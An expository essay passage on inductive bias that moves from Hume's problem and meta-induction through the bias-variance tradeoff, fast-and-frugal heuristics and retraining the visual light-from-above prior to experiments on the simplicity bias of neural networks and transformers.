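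The theorem applies only to hypotheses that data can prove or refute, so it doesn't cover the original coin. Even a million tails in a row has some probability under both "80%" and "50%", so no number of flips can conclusively refute either. Konstantin Genin has developed a statistical version, which limits how much a method's chance of giving the right answer can fall as the sample grows. The result also depends on which possibilities someone allows at the start. In some versions of Goodman's puzzle, the method with the fewest retractions predicts that emeralds are grue.

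### Choosing methods by their track record

In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Gerhard Schurz proposes applying induction to prediction methods instead of events. His "meta-inductivist" predicts by averaging all available forecasts, giving more weight to methods that have done better so far. The methods could include a scientist's, a clairvoyant's, and one that always expects the opposite of what has happened before.

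Theorems from computer science support this policy. If there are *m* methods and errors lie between 0 and 1, one standard way of setting the weights ensures that after *n* forecasts, under squared error:

average error ≤ average error of the best method + √(ln *m* / 2*n*)

If one method always forecasts 50% and another always forecasts 80%, the last term is below 0.02 after 1,000 flips. The guarantee doesn't assume a fixed chance of heads or independent flips. It holds even against a machine that reads each forecast and then shows the result the forecast made less likely, because none of the methods on the list can have done well against it either.

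Schurz argues from this that the theorem justifies meta-induction without assuming anything about what nature will do. Ordinary inductive methods have had the best track record so far, so following meta-induction now means using them. If the argument works, it answers Hume without circular reasoning.

The theorem supports less than Schurz needs, because it compares totals over a long series and allows the forecasts in any one stretch to be bad. If someone replaced the coin with a fair one after 10,000 flips, the method with the best record would then be the wrong one to follow. Meta-induction would eventually adjust, but the theorem gives no reason to expect its next forecast to be accurate. The theorem also requires a limited list of methods, which someone has to draw up. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time and the only methods available forecast 50% and 60%, the meta-inductivist will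 do about as well as the method that forecasts 60%.

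## Human judgment: when biased rules succeed, fail and change

Meta-induction does well over a long series of forecasts, but people often have to judge from only a few cases. With so few cases, a rule that is systematically wrong can come closer to the truth than one that is right on average. Some psychologists use this to defend mental shortcuts that others regard as errors.

### How a biased estimate can beat an unbiased one

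A commuter has taken a new bus ten times and wants to estimate how often it runs late. She knows that buses across the city run late about half the time. She could use the share of her own rides that were late, ignore her rides and say 50%, or take the midpoint between the two.

Suppose this bus is late 60% of the time, independently from one day to the next. The share of late rides is then right on average, but in ten rides it could easily come out at 40% or 80%. The midpoint is too low on average and varies only half as much. To compare the estimates, we can imagine many commuters who each take ten rides, and average their squared errors. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, split this average into two parts:

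average squared error = (average estimate − truth)² + average of (estimate − average estimate)²

The first part is the square of the statistical bias. The second is the variance, which measures how much the estimates scatter from sample to sample. The formula comes from writing each error as (estimate − average estimate) + (average estimate − truth), squaring the sum, and averaging over samples. This gives the two parts plus twice the average product of the two differences. That average is zero because the estimates' deviations above and below their own average cancel out.

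| Estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Total if the bus is late 90% of the time | Total after 1,000 rides (late 60% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of her rides that were late | 0 | 0.0240 | 0.0240 | 0.0090 | 0.0002 |
| Midpoint | 0.0025 | 0.0060 | 0.0085 | 0.0423 | 0.0026 |
| Always 50% | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.1600 | 0.0100 |

With ten rides, the unbiased estimate is the worst of the three. The commuter would do better to ignore her own experience completely, and better still to take the midpoint. But if the bus is late 90% of the time, or if she has taken it 1,000 times, the unbiased estimate is best.

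Many learning methods have a setting that controls this tradeoff. For example, one can predict a house's price by averaging the prices of the *k* most similar houses sold. If *k* is 1, the prediction depends heavily on one sale. If *k* covers every sale on record, the prediction is steady but the same for every house. Geman and colleagues recommend an intermediate setting for most problems. For a method to eventually reach the truth, they generally recommend removing bias slowly as the data accumulate.

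Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, shows the same effect with curves. He generated 100 samples of ten noisy points from a quadratic curve and fitted a straight line, a quadratic and an eighth-degree polynomial to each. The straight lines all missed the bend in much the same way. The eighth-degree polynomials, the most flexible of the three, were close to the true curve on average but varied wildly from one sample to the next. The quadratics were also close on average, and they varied much less. When he repeated this with 100 points per sample, the eighth-degree polynomials were about as stable as the quadratics.

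He suggests that people may have strong biases for some kinds of learning and weak ones for others, which bears on the long dispute over how much they bring to learning. People who must learn from little data need strong biases that suit the problem, as Chomsky and others think children do when learning grammar. Flexibility matters more when people have plenty of data and many kinds of problem to solve.

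### Deciding on one good reason

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that ignores some of the available information. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton describe one that baseball players use to catch a ball that is already high in the air. The player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. He arrives where the ball comes down without working out its speed, its spin or the wind.

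Most people would expect such rules to trade accuracy for speed. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that they can be more accurate than methods that use all the information, even when the information is free and there is unlimited time to think. Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses yes/no cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, and has three steps:

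1. Look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue for which one city has a "yes" and the other a "no".
3. Choose the city with the "yes".

If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses. A cue's validity is the share of its inferences that are correct. Suppose someone knows the order of six cities by size, and the largest, the second and the fourth have a team. Pairing each of these with each of the three cities without a team gives nine pairs that the cue separates. The city with the team is larger in every pair except the fourth city against the third, so the validity is 8/9, or 89%. If every city except the second and the smallest has a university, that cue separates eight pairs. The city with the university is larger in five of them, so the validity is 63%.

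If neither of two new cities has a team, someone using take-the-best checks universities next. If only one city has a university, they choose that city without considering airports or any other cue. The remaining cues can't override the first one that separates the pair, just as no later letters can put "azure" after "bad" in a dictionary.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best in 1999 on 20 real data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, from cues such as writing scores. They compared the rule with multiple regression, which finds the weights for the cues that best fit the known cases, and tallying, which gives every cue the same weight. They fitted each method to one half of the data and tested it on the other half. Take-the-best chose correctly 71% of the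 time on average, tallying 69% and regression 68%. Take-the-best looked up only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two.

Regression had fitted the first half of the data very well, better than tallying, but it was no longer ahead on new cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by the tradeoff between bias and variance. Regression has to estimate how each cue relates to the outcome once the others are taken into account, and with few cases these estimates change a lot from sample to sample. Take-the-best ignores how the cues overlap, so it has less to estimate. Its predictions are more biased but vary less.

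The result surprised people, including the researchers, who had expected to lose a little accuracy in exchange for simplicity. When they asked audiences to guess the outcome, experienced decision theorists put take-the-best five to ten percentage points behind regression, and nobody expected it to win. But it won by only three points, averaged over 20 data sets, ten of which came from a single textbook on regression. The simulations tested how well the rule works, so they don't show how often people use it.

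### Where ignoring information helps

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of an environment. This is close to judging a bias by its reliability in a stated environment, but Todd and Gigerenzer also aim to identify which features of the environment make the heuristic work. If researchers did not identify those features, the idea would be of little use, because they could call any successful rule well adapted after the fact.

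Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth proposed in 1975 that tallying, which gives every cue equal weight, tends to do well when the best weighted combination of cues explains no more than half of the variation in the outcome, when there are ten or fewer known cases per cue, and when the cues are correlated. Under these conditions, there is little to gain from finding the right weights and a good chance of getting them wrong. Gigerenzer and Brighton add that such conditions are not rare in natural environments.

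Engineers at General Motors had a problem of a different kind, which Geman and colleagues describe. They were trying out a new way to cast engine parts, in which molten metal replaces a Styrofoam model packed in sand. They had recorded 80 variables, such as temperatures and pressures, for 470 castings, and no single variable did much to predict which castings would fail. Take-the-best would have had almost nothing to go on. A decision-tree program called CART found combinations of settings that cut the scrap rate by more than 75%. (A statistician had first adapted the program to the realities of the factory.)

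Todd and Gigerenzer introduce their approach with a short decision tree that Leo Breiman and colleagues designed for heart attack patients. If a patient's systolic blood pressure is below 91, the doctor treats the case as high risk. Otherwise, anyone under 62.5 years old is low risk. For older patients, the decision depends on whether their heartbeat is abnormally fast. The tree ignores most of the available measurements, yet it classifies patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods.

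A rule that uses little information for each decision can still depend on a lot of earlier learning. The doctor's tree has only three questions, but someone had to find them and their cut-offs among all the possible ones. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that building decision trees can take a lot of computation, and they count avoiding this stage as an advantage of their own heuristics. But even take-the-best needs an order of cues, and a person who has compared only a few cities may get that order wrong.

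### Heuristics as extreme priors

The commuter's three estimates differ only in how much they discount her experience. Each is the share of late rides after adding some number of imaginary rides, half of them late, to her ten real ones. The plain share adds none, and the midpoint adds ten. "Always 50%" adds infinitely many, so no number of real rides can change it. In Bayesian terms, the imaginary rides are a prior, and the first and last estimates give it the least and most possible weight.

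In the original case, where the bus is late 60% of the time, adding 24 imaginary rides gives the lowest possible total error, 0.0071. The total is 0.0240 with no imaginary rides (the plain share) and 0.0100 with infinitely many ("always 50%"). "Always 50%" beats the plain share only because the plain share makes no use of what she knows about other buses.

In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that Bayesian versions of regression become heuristics such as tallying and take-the-best when the prior is infinitely strong. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, with no prior. When they varied the prior's strength between these extremes, intermediate strengths gave the best predictions.

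In the contest over 20 data sets, take-the-best beat ordinary regression, which had no protection against overfitting small samples. This shows that ordinary regression can rely too much on the data. It doesn't show that ignoring information is the best remedy, because a method that gives the same information less weight, without discarding it, can do better still. If so, Gigerenzer and Brighton are right that bias can improve accuracy, but "less is more" overstates the case.

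Heuristics still have one practical advantage, since nobody has to choose the strength of a prior. The figure of 24 imaginary rides depends on how often the bus is really late, which the commuter doesn't know. If it is late 90% of the time, the best number is about half a ride. She could try to learn a good number from her records of other buses, or test several by cross-validation, but with very few records she might choose badly.

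### Shortcuts as a source of error

Many people associate heuristics with mistakes because of the experiments on judgment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began publishing in the 1970s. In one of the most famous, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice. Most judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge the probability that Linda belongs to a group by how closely she resembles a typical member, a heuristic they called representativeness.

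Gigerenzer and Brighton credit this research with drawing psychologists' attention to heuristics, but they have two complaints. The first is that Kahneman and Tversky often described heuristics as sometimes good and sometimes bad, while nearly every experiment aimed to show people violating a rule of logic or probability. The second is that labels such as "representativeness" and "availability" (judging something to be common because examples come easily to mind) replaced exact models. Researchers can check how often take-the-best is right, and in which environments, because it gives an answer for every pair of cities, which a one-word label does not.

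The first complaint is fair as far as reliability is concerned. An experimenter who looks for questions that people get wrong will learn how a heuristic fails but not how often, just as a book of optical illusions doesn't show how well people usually see. The 20 data sets are a better sample for estimating how often heuristics fail, though they also reflect what researchers happened to collect.

But the answer about Linda is wrong in any environment, even if the same kind of judgment succeeds with cities and schools, because two things can't be more probable together than one of them is alone. Like the lamp forecasts that added up to 130%, the answer is inconsistent. Yet someone who expects a bird-like animal to lay eggs is also judging by resemblance, and will nearly always be right. Kahneman and Tversky's experiments are strong evidence that people's probabilities can be inconsistent, but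 weaker evidence that people would be better off if they stopped judging by resemblance.

### Light from above

Vision is a clearer case, because experimenters can control the environment and then see whether the bias changes. Most people see a grey disc on a page as a bump if it is light at the top and dark at the bottom, and as a dent if the page is turned upside down.

The disc's shading alone doesn't determine its shape, because a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below can produce the same image. Johnson points out that both interpretations are wrong, since the disc is ink on a flat page. People see depth because the visual system assumes that light comes from above.

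Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, describe the assumption as a prior over the direction of the light. Their model gives the probability that a person will call a disc a bump:

P("bump") = P(light from the disc's bright side) / [P(light from the bright side) + P(light from the opposite side)]

If someone's visual system treats light from above as nine times as likely as light from below, they will see a disc with a bright top as a bump 90% of the time. Researchers can work out where a person expects light to come from by turning discs to many angles and recording whether the person sees each one as a bump.

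The assumption usually works because the sun is overhead. Johnson suggests that creatures on the sea floor, where light might come from cracks in the earth below, would need the opposite assumption. For people, a printed disc designed to exploit the bias is an unusual environment, which makes it a clear example of what Antony means by a sound bias in bad circumstances. It also helps that the prior is easy to override and has most influence where the scene offers no better information. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, reports an experiment by Morgenstern and colleagues in which barely visible cues to the light's true direction, such as faint shadows, were enough to override it.

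Other visual biases also match the world fairly well. Seriès and Seitz (2013), in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, review a study in which people judged the angle of blurry lines. When the lines were hard to see, people's answers leaned towards vertical and horizontal. The researchers worked out what prior would produce these errors and found that it matched the angles of edges in a collection of photographs, where vertical and horizontal edges are especially common. The errors in the laboratory came from an assumption that improves people's guesses elsewhere.

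Researchers have disagreed about whether the light prior is innate. Wayne Hershberger raised chickens in cages lit from below and found that they still behaved as if light came from above, which suggests that chickens don't learn the prior from experience. In people the prior seems less rigid. Colombo cites studies of children aged 4 to 12 in which a preference for seeing bumps had more influence early on, and the light prior gained influence only later. One explanation is that young children judge "above" relative to their own bodies, and before they can walk, light doesn't come from a consistent direction by that measure. A prior could be innate and still change with experience, so retraining is a more direct test of whether it can be corrected.

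### Retraining the eye by touch

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) write in *Re-learning the light source prior* that vision uses assumptions about the structure of the world to interpret ambiguous images. Colombo describes an experiment from the same year in which the three researchers tested whether touch could change one of these assumptions. Adults first judged whether shaded shapes were bumps or dents, and their answers indicated that they expected light from roughly overhead. In training, they judged shapes again and then felt each one, and the shapes they felt were consistent with light coming from further to the side. Afterwards they judged the original images without touching anything. The direction they expected light from had moved significantly towards the side, so some of the images now looked different to them.

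The 2010 study used a similar method to investigate what makes such training work. Observers looked at four shaded discs with one eye while a force-feedback device pushed against one finger, so that they seemed to feel solid shapes where they saw the discs. Each person first made 192 judgments by sight alone. The experimenters used these to locate that person's light prior, then made the felt shapes consistent with a light source 30° to one side of it. Some discs that had looked like bumps now felt like dents, and vice versa.

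In each training trial, the observer explored all four discs by sight and touch for at least seven seconds. One disc then appeared alone, and the observer judged its shape by eye before touching it to check. The first day's session lasted three hours and alternated between training and tests without touch. A significant shift appeared on the first day and grew on the second.

A second group had the same touch training but also saw the discs in depth with both eyes. This gave them more information about the true shapes, but they learned much less. Only their last test on the second day differed significantly from where they had started. A Bayesian learner with this additional evidence should have learned at least as much as the first group.

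Adams and colleagues considered two explanations. A conflict between sight and touch may be an especially strong signal, and seeing in depth removed that conflict. Or people may have to make a mistake before they learn. An observer in the first group would see a bump, touch it, and discover a dent, while an observer in the second group saw the dent immediately and had nothing to revise.

To decide between these, the researchers trained a third group without touch. A green dot moved over the discs along the path that an earlier observer's finger had taken, and a disc appeared in depth only while the dot was on it. These observers therefore formed a first impression and then saw that it was wrong. They learned as much as the touch group. Adams and colleagues call this correction of a first impression the "oops" factor, and conclude that people adjust a perceptual assumption faster when new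 evidence overturns what they have just seen.

In the theorems about evidence overcoming a prior, only the content of the evidence matters. This finding shows that in people, its timing matters too. Someone who receives the right answer along with the question may never notice that their own assumption would have given the wrong one.

### How far the retraining carries over

When 14 observers from the first two groups returned for further tests over the following week, both groups still showed a significant shift, even though going home to ordinary daylight between sessions should have undone the training. Adams and colleagues think the observers treated what they had learned as specific to the laboratory, so experience outdoors neither supported nor contradicted it.

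*Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts* provides more direct evidence that people can hold separate assumptions about where light comes from in different contexts. After a few hours of training by sight and touch, observers expected red light to come from roughly overhead and green light from a direction 10° away. Observers learned more when the experimenters mixed red and green trials than when they presented them in separate blocks.

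Seriès and Seitz distinguish between structural expectations, which affect everything a person sees, and contextual ones, which apply only in a particular setting. On this view, touch training may have left intact the old assumption that light comes from above and added an exception to it. That would be a limited but sensible correction, because light still came from above outside the experiment, and replacing the assumption completely would have made the observers worse at seeing shapes almost everywhere else.

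In the 2004 experiment, people's answers also shifted on a task they had not trained on, in which they judged which side of an angled object was lighter with nothing to show where the light came from. Seriès and Seitz cite a later study by Adams that measured people's light priors in three tasks: finding an odd object among others, judging shape, and judging how much light a surface reflects. People's results in the three tasks were strongly correlated, which suggests that people use the same prior in all three.

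Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, trained people by touch and tested them on finding an odd disc among others. The training weakened their preference for seeing bumps in this task but didn't change their assumption that light comes from above, even though Adams and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that this assumption can adapt. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* argues that people don't use a single lighting assumption to judge both lightness and shape. Correcting a bias in one task therefore may not correct it in another, even when both seem to depend on the same assumption.

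Experience can change other visual biases besides the light prior. When the image is unclear, people tend to see moving objects as slower than they are, probably because most objects are still or slow. Seriès and Seitz describe an experiment in which people viewed faster motion over several sessions. By the end, they made the errors of someone who expects objects to move quickly. Part of each day's change lasted until the next day. In another experiment, people who at first tended to see ellipses as tilted circles relied less on this assumption after looking at many ellipses of random shapes.

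### Training judgment

Training can also reduce biases in reasoning. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with an instructional video or a computer game reduced several of them, including confirmation bias and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Some of the improvement lasted at least two months. The game was more effective than the video. It also gave players practice and feedback on their own mistakes, much as touching a disc did for the observers. That feedback may not be why the game worked better, since games and videos differ in many other ways.

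Outside feedback is important because people are poor at finding their own biases, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Johnson's account of perception suggests why looking inward and finding no bias is weak evidence that there is none. People learned about the light-from-above assumption from vision science. They could not have found it by examining their own experience, in which a shaded disc just looks like a bump. If social biases work the same way, people could sincerely search their own thoughts and still miss them.

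Knowing about a bias may not remove it either. A person who has read about the shaded discs will still see bumps and dents on the page. They can decide not to believe what they see, but to do that they need to know when the bias is likely to mislead them.

An observer can touch a disc and learn within seconds whether it is a bump. Many everyday judgments are never tested this way. A manager who thinks quiet people make poor sales staff, and hires only talkative ones, never sees how well quiet people would sell, just as the learner never saw its coin spun.

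## Measuring the simplicity bias of neural networks

Researchers can run a small neural network on every possible input and retrain it a thousand times from different starting weights, whereas psychologists have to infer people's visual assumptions from a few hundred judgments. Such experiments show that many networks favour simple functions. Researchers became interested in this bias while trying to explain why large networks predict well at all.

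### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, studied image classifiers with 24 to 179 adjustable weights per training picture. One of their data sets was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. A network with so many weights can easily fit chance patterns in its training pictures, yet these networks classified new pictures well.

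Zhang and colleagues then replaced all the training labels with random ones, so a cat might be labelled "truck", and trained the networks again with the same settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but on new pictures they were wrong about 90% of the time, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. They could therefore have fitted the real labels in a vast number of ways, most of them useless for new pictures, just like the lamp learner with all 256 rules available. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) includes a result from Zhang's group that even a two-layer network can fit any labels if it has more weights than training cases.

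Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment with random labels counts against the idea that gradient descent can reach only a small class of the functions the network can represent. If that class were small enough to give a useful guarantee, every function in it would have similar errors on the training pictures and on new ones. With random labels, any function gets about 90% of new pictures wrong, so the training error should also have been near 90%, but it was close to zero.

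The usual precautions against overfitting don't solve the puzzle either. When Zhang's group switched off weight decay, dropout (which disables random units during training) and data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the pictures), the networks did only slightly worse on new pictures. With the precautions on, most of the networks could still fit random labels very closely.

Networks trained on random labels still learn something about the pictures. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training networks on random labels sometimes helped when they were later retrained on new pictures. In other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialized.

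### How gradient descent breaks a tie

When many functions fit the data perfectly, training ends at one of them. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Zhang's group showed that if its weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Suppose there is one training case, in which two inputs both equal 1 and the right output is 6. Any two weights that add up to 6 will fit, including 6 and 0, 10 and −4, or 3 and 3. If both weights start at zero, the loss has the same slope for each, so they rise together and stop at 3 and 3, even though the loss doesn't reward small or equal weights. The squares of these weights add up to 18, compared with 36 for 6 and 0.

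Adding inputs makes the solution smaller still. With a single input of 1, the only weight that fits is 6, and its square is 36. With three inputs of 1, gradient descent ends at weights of 2, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 12. If small weights count as simple, the larger model's solution is simpler.

The simplicity bias may explain double descent, which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described in 2019. They tested neural networks, decision trees and other learners at increasing capacity. Error on new cases first fell and then rose, as the bias-variance tradeoff predicts. But once a model was large enough to fit the training data perfectly, increasing its size further reduced the error again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that researchers believe the second fall comes from the bias of the training method. Belkin attributes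 it to larger model classes containing smoother functions that fit the data perfectly, which training can find.

Other researchers had seen the effect decades earlier, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reproduces it even with simple linear models. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several of Belkin's learners, the second fall disappears if one measures capacity by the effective number of parameters, but they did not address deep learning.

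### Counting the functions that random networks compute

One can also measure a network's bias before training. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and two colleagues introduced this method in 2018. They gave a network random weights, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this many times to see which functions came up most often. They found a strong preference for simple functions and argued that it explains why networks predict well. But they couldn't change the preference much, so some other property of the networks might explain why they predict well.

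In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to change the simplicity bias. They used the lamp problem with seven switches, which has 128 settings and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible rules. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and ran each network on all 128 settings. Each network's answers, written in order, form a string of 128 digits that identifies its rule. The fraction of networks that produce a given string estimates that rule's prior probability.

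Mingard and colleagues measured a rule's complexity with a version of Lempel–Ziv complexity, because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) explains the idea as building a dictionary of the patterns in a string, so that a repetitive string needs only a few entries. One version reads the string from left to right and ends each piece at the first digit that stops it from being a copy of something earlier. With four switches, the rule "the last switch is on" gives 0101010101010101, which has three pieces (0, 1 and the rest, which copies what came before). An irregular string such as 0110100010111001 has seven (0, 1, 10, 100, 0101, 1100 and 1).

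The result depends on the order in which one lists the settings, and *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) warns that the predictions of Kolmogorov complexity likewise depend on the choice of encoding. Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures gave similar results for their networks, so the bias is less likely to be an artefact of the measure they chose.

A rule's probability fell steeply as its complexity *K* rose, roughly within the limit

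probability of a rule ≤ 2^(−a*K* + b)

where *a* and *b* are constants. This is only an upper limit, so a simple rule can still be rare.

### Making the bias weaker

The units in the main experiments used tanh, which maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. A tanh unit responds gradually to its inputs when the weights are small, but jumps almost directly from one extreme to the other when they are large. After ten layers of such jumps, a small change in the input can completely change the output. Mingard and colleagues could therefore weaken the simplicity bias by drawing the random weights from a wider distribution. They compared a strongly biased network, whose weights had a standard deviation of 1, with a less biased one, whose weights had a standard deviation of 8.

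For each target rule, they trained both networks on 64 of the 128 settings until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts. On simple targets, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors. Its advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both networks did badly. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on any target.

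The two networks also tended to make opposite mistakes. The strongly biased network most often settled on a rule simpler than the target, while the other typically settled on one that was too complex.

Even with the weaker bias, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule. The bias still failed because complex rules are so numerous. The number of rules with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so each rule's probability has to fall at least as fast as 2⁻ᴷ to keep the complex rules, taken together, from outweighing the simple ones.

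Suppose each rule's probability falls as 2^(−0.8*K*) instead. A particular rule of complexity 20 is then 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) times as likely as one of complexity 100. But there are 2⁸⁰ times as many rules of complexity 100, so a random network is 2¹⁶ (65,536) times as likely to compute a rule of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20. In the strongly biased network, the two effects nearly cancelled, so all levels of complexity were about equally likely.

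Mingard and colleagues also tried a restriction bias, discarding every rule above a certain complexity. All the learners did best when the limit matched the target's complexity, and usually couldn't fit the data when it was lower. As the limit rose above the target's complexity, the random learner's error grew steadily, while the strongly biased network's error hardly changed because the network rarely picked very complex rules anyway.

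### How much the training method adds

Wider starting weights can also change how gradient descent proceeds, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the prior caused the difference. To test whether it did, Mingard and colleagues tried to predict the trained networks' behaviour without training any. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best rules at that level would fit the data. For example, a rule that disagrees with the target at 10% of the settings has about a 0.1% chance (0.9⁶⁴) of fitting 64 randomly drawn cases.

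These predictions captured the main differences between the trained networks across different targets and training set sizes. Gradient descent seems to find each function about as often as one would by drawing networks with random weights and keeping only those that fit the training data. This supports the view that architecture and starting weights produce most of the simplicity bias, at least in small networks. Mingard and colleagues accept that training also adds useful biases, and think these probably account for much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4.

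They found the same pattern when they trained fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution and adding layers both weakened the bias and increased the errors. When they made the digit task more complex by corrupting 25% or 50% of the labels, the strongly biased network lost some of its advantage. They had to use a different complexity measure for these experiments, and the networks were too large for the full calculation. They also couldn't make the bias much stronger than normal, so the experiments show the harm of too little simplicity bias but don't test the effect of too much.

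### A preference for gradual change

Frequency is another measure of simplicity. A function has low frequency if its output changes gradually as the input changes, and high frequency if the output rises and falls rapidly. Fourier analysis splits a function into waves of different frequencies, so researchers can measure how much of each frequency the function contains.

Damien Teney and colleagues applied this method to networks with random weights in 2024. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) reports that Teney's team found the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture, above all the activation function, the fixed function each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Other research suggests that gradient descent then strengthens the preference.

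Mingard and colleagues also found that the activation function matters. Increasing the spread of the weights weakened the simplicity bias of tanh networks but barely affected networks that used ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. In the simple case where each unit only applies ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by a positive number, so a yes/no answer that depends on whether the output is positive stays the same. Doubling the weights of a tanh network can change the answer, because it alters how abruptly each unit responds.

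### Image tasks that gain from a stronger bias

Chang and colleagues studied whether simplicity bias matters in larger networks and on more realistic tasks. They used three versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with written descriptions. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are convolutional, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer learns how much each part of the input should influence the others.

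One way to measure simplicity bias is to split two pictures into coarse and fine detail, gradually blend one kind of detail from the second picture into the first, and record how much the network's output changes. The measure is the network's sensitivity to coarse detail divided by its sensitivity to fine detail. Smoother activation functions raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 in ResNet-50. A transformer's ratio started at 3.18, and rescaling the signals inside the network changed it. An older measure, based on how much the output changed overall, showed no consistent trend.

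This ratio is a less direct measure than Teney's, because it concerns frequencies in the image rather than in the function the network computes. A network could in principle respond gradually to fine detail, but Chang and colleagues argue that relying on fine detail in natural images generally requires rapidly varying functions.

The table compares the unaltered networks' scores after further training to the best scores Chang and colleagues obtained by altering the bias. They could strengthen the ResNets' bias but not weaken it.

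| Task | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets (accuracy, %) | 90.7 → 92.1, stronger bias | 91.8 → 92.7, stronger bias | 93.7 → 94.0, stronger bias |
| Wildlife photographs, familiar and unfamiliar conditions (F1 score) | 34.9 → 36.6, stronger bias | 35.9 → 39.5, stronger bias | 35.3 → 36.7, weaker bias |
| CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and other damage (accuracy, %) | 79.7 → 81.3, stronger bias | 84.2 → 85.7, stronger bias | 91.4, best unaltered |
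| CIFAR-10 with the PGD attack (accuracy, %) | 41.2, best unaltered | 33.9 → 35.5, slightly stronger bias | 21.7 → 32.5, weaker bias |

The F1 score combines missed animals and false identifications into one number. PGD is an adversarial attack. It uses the slopes of the network's loss to find tiny changes to a picture that make the network misclassify it.

The study concludes that different tasks need different amounts of simplicity bias. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so most of the useful information is in coarse features. The wildlife photographs have higher resolution and more intricate patterns, which may explain why the best setting for them kept more sensitivity to fine detail.

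The evidence for this is only suggestive, because many of the differences are small and the tables don't show how much scores varied between training runs. Chang and colleagues write in their summary that a stronger bias helped all three networks on the wildlife photographs, but the transformer did best with a weaker one. The transformer also did slightly better with a stronger bias than with no change, which looks more like chance variation than a clear effect of bias strength.

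The effect is larger under PGD attacks. At the strongest bias tested, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 26.6%. Chang and colleagues think that resisting attacks requires more complex boundaries between classes. Alternatively, a smoother network may give the attacker more useful gradients. Altered images made with the smoothest ResNet-50 also fooled an unmodified ResNet-101 slightly more often, lowering its accuracy from 55.3% to 53.5%, as expected if smoothness helps the attacker.

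### Transformers and language models

Researchers often measure simplicity in language models by average sensitivity, which is how much the output changes on average when one word or part of a word changes. In the lamp example, flipping only one switch in seven changes the answer under the rule "the first switch is on", while flipping any switch changes it under the parity rule, where the lamp is lit when an odd number of switches are on.

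*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, and struggle to learn parity. But average sensitivity doesn't fully explain the behaviour of language models such as GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa, whose outputs often depend on only a few of the input words. Instead of average sensitivity, the paper proposes measuring how stable the output is under random noise.

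*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that deep transformers also usually learn simple patterns first, picking up relationships among a few inputs before relationships among many. It adds that larger networks seem to have an extra simplicity bias, although even small ones can represent very complicated functions.

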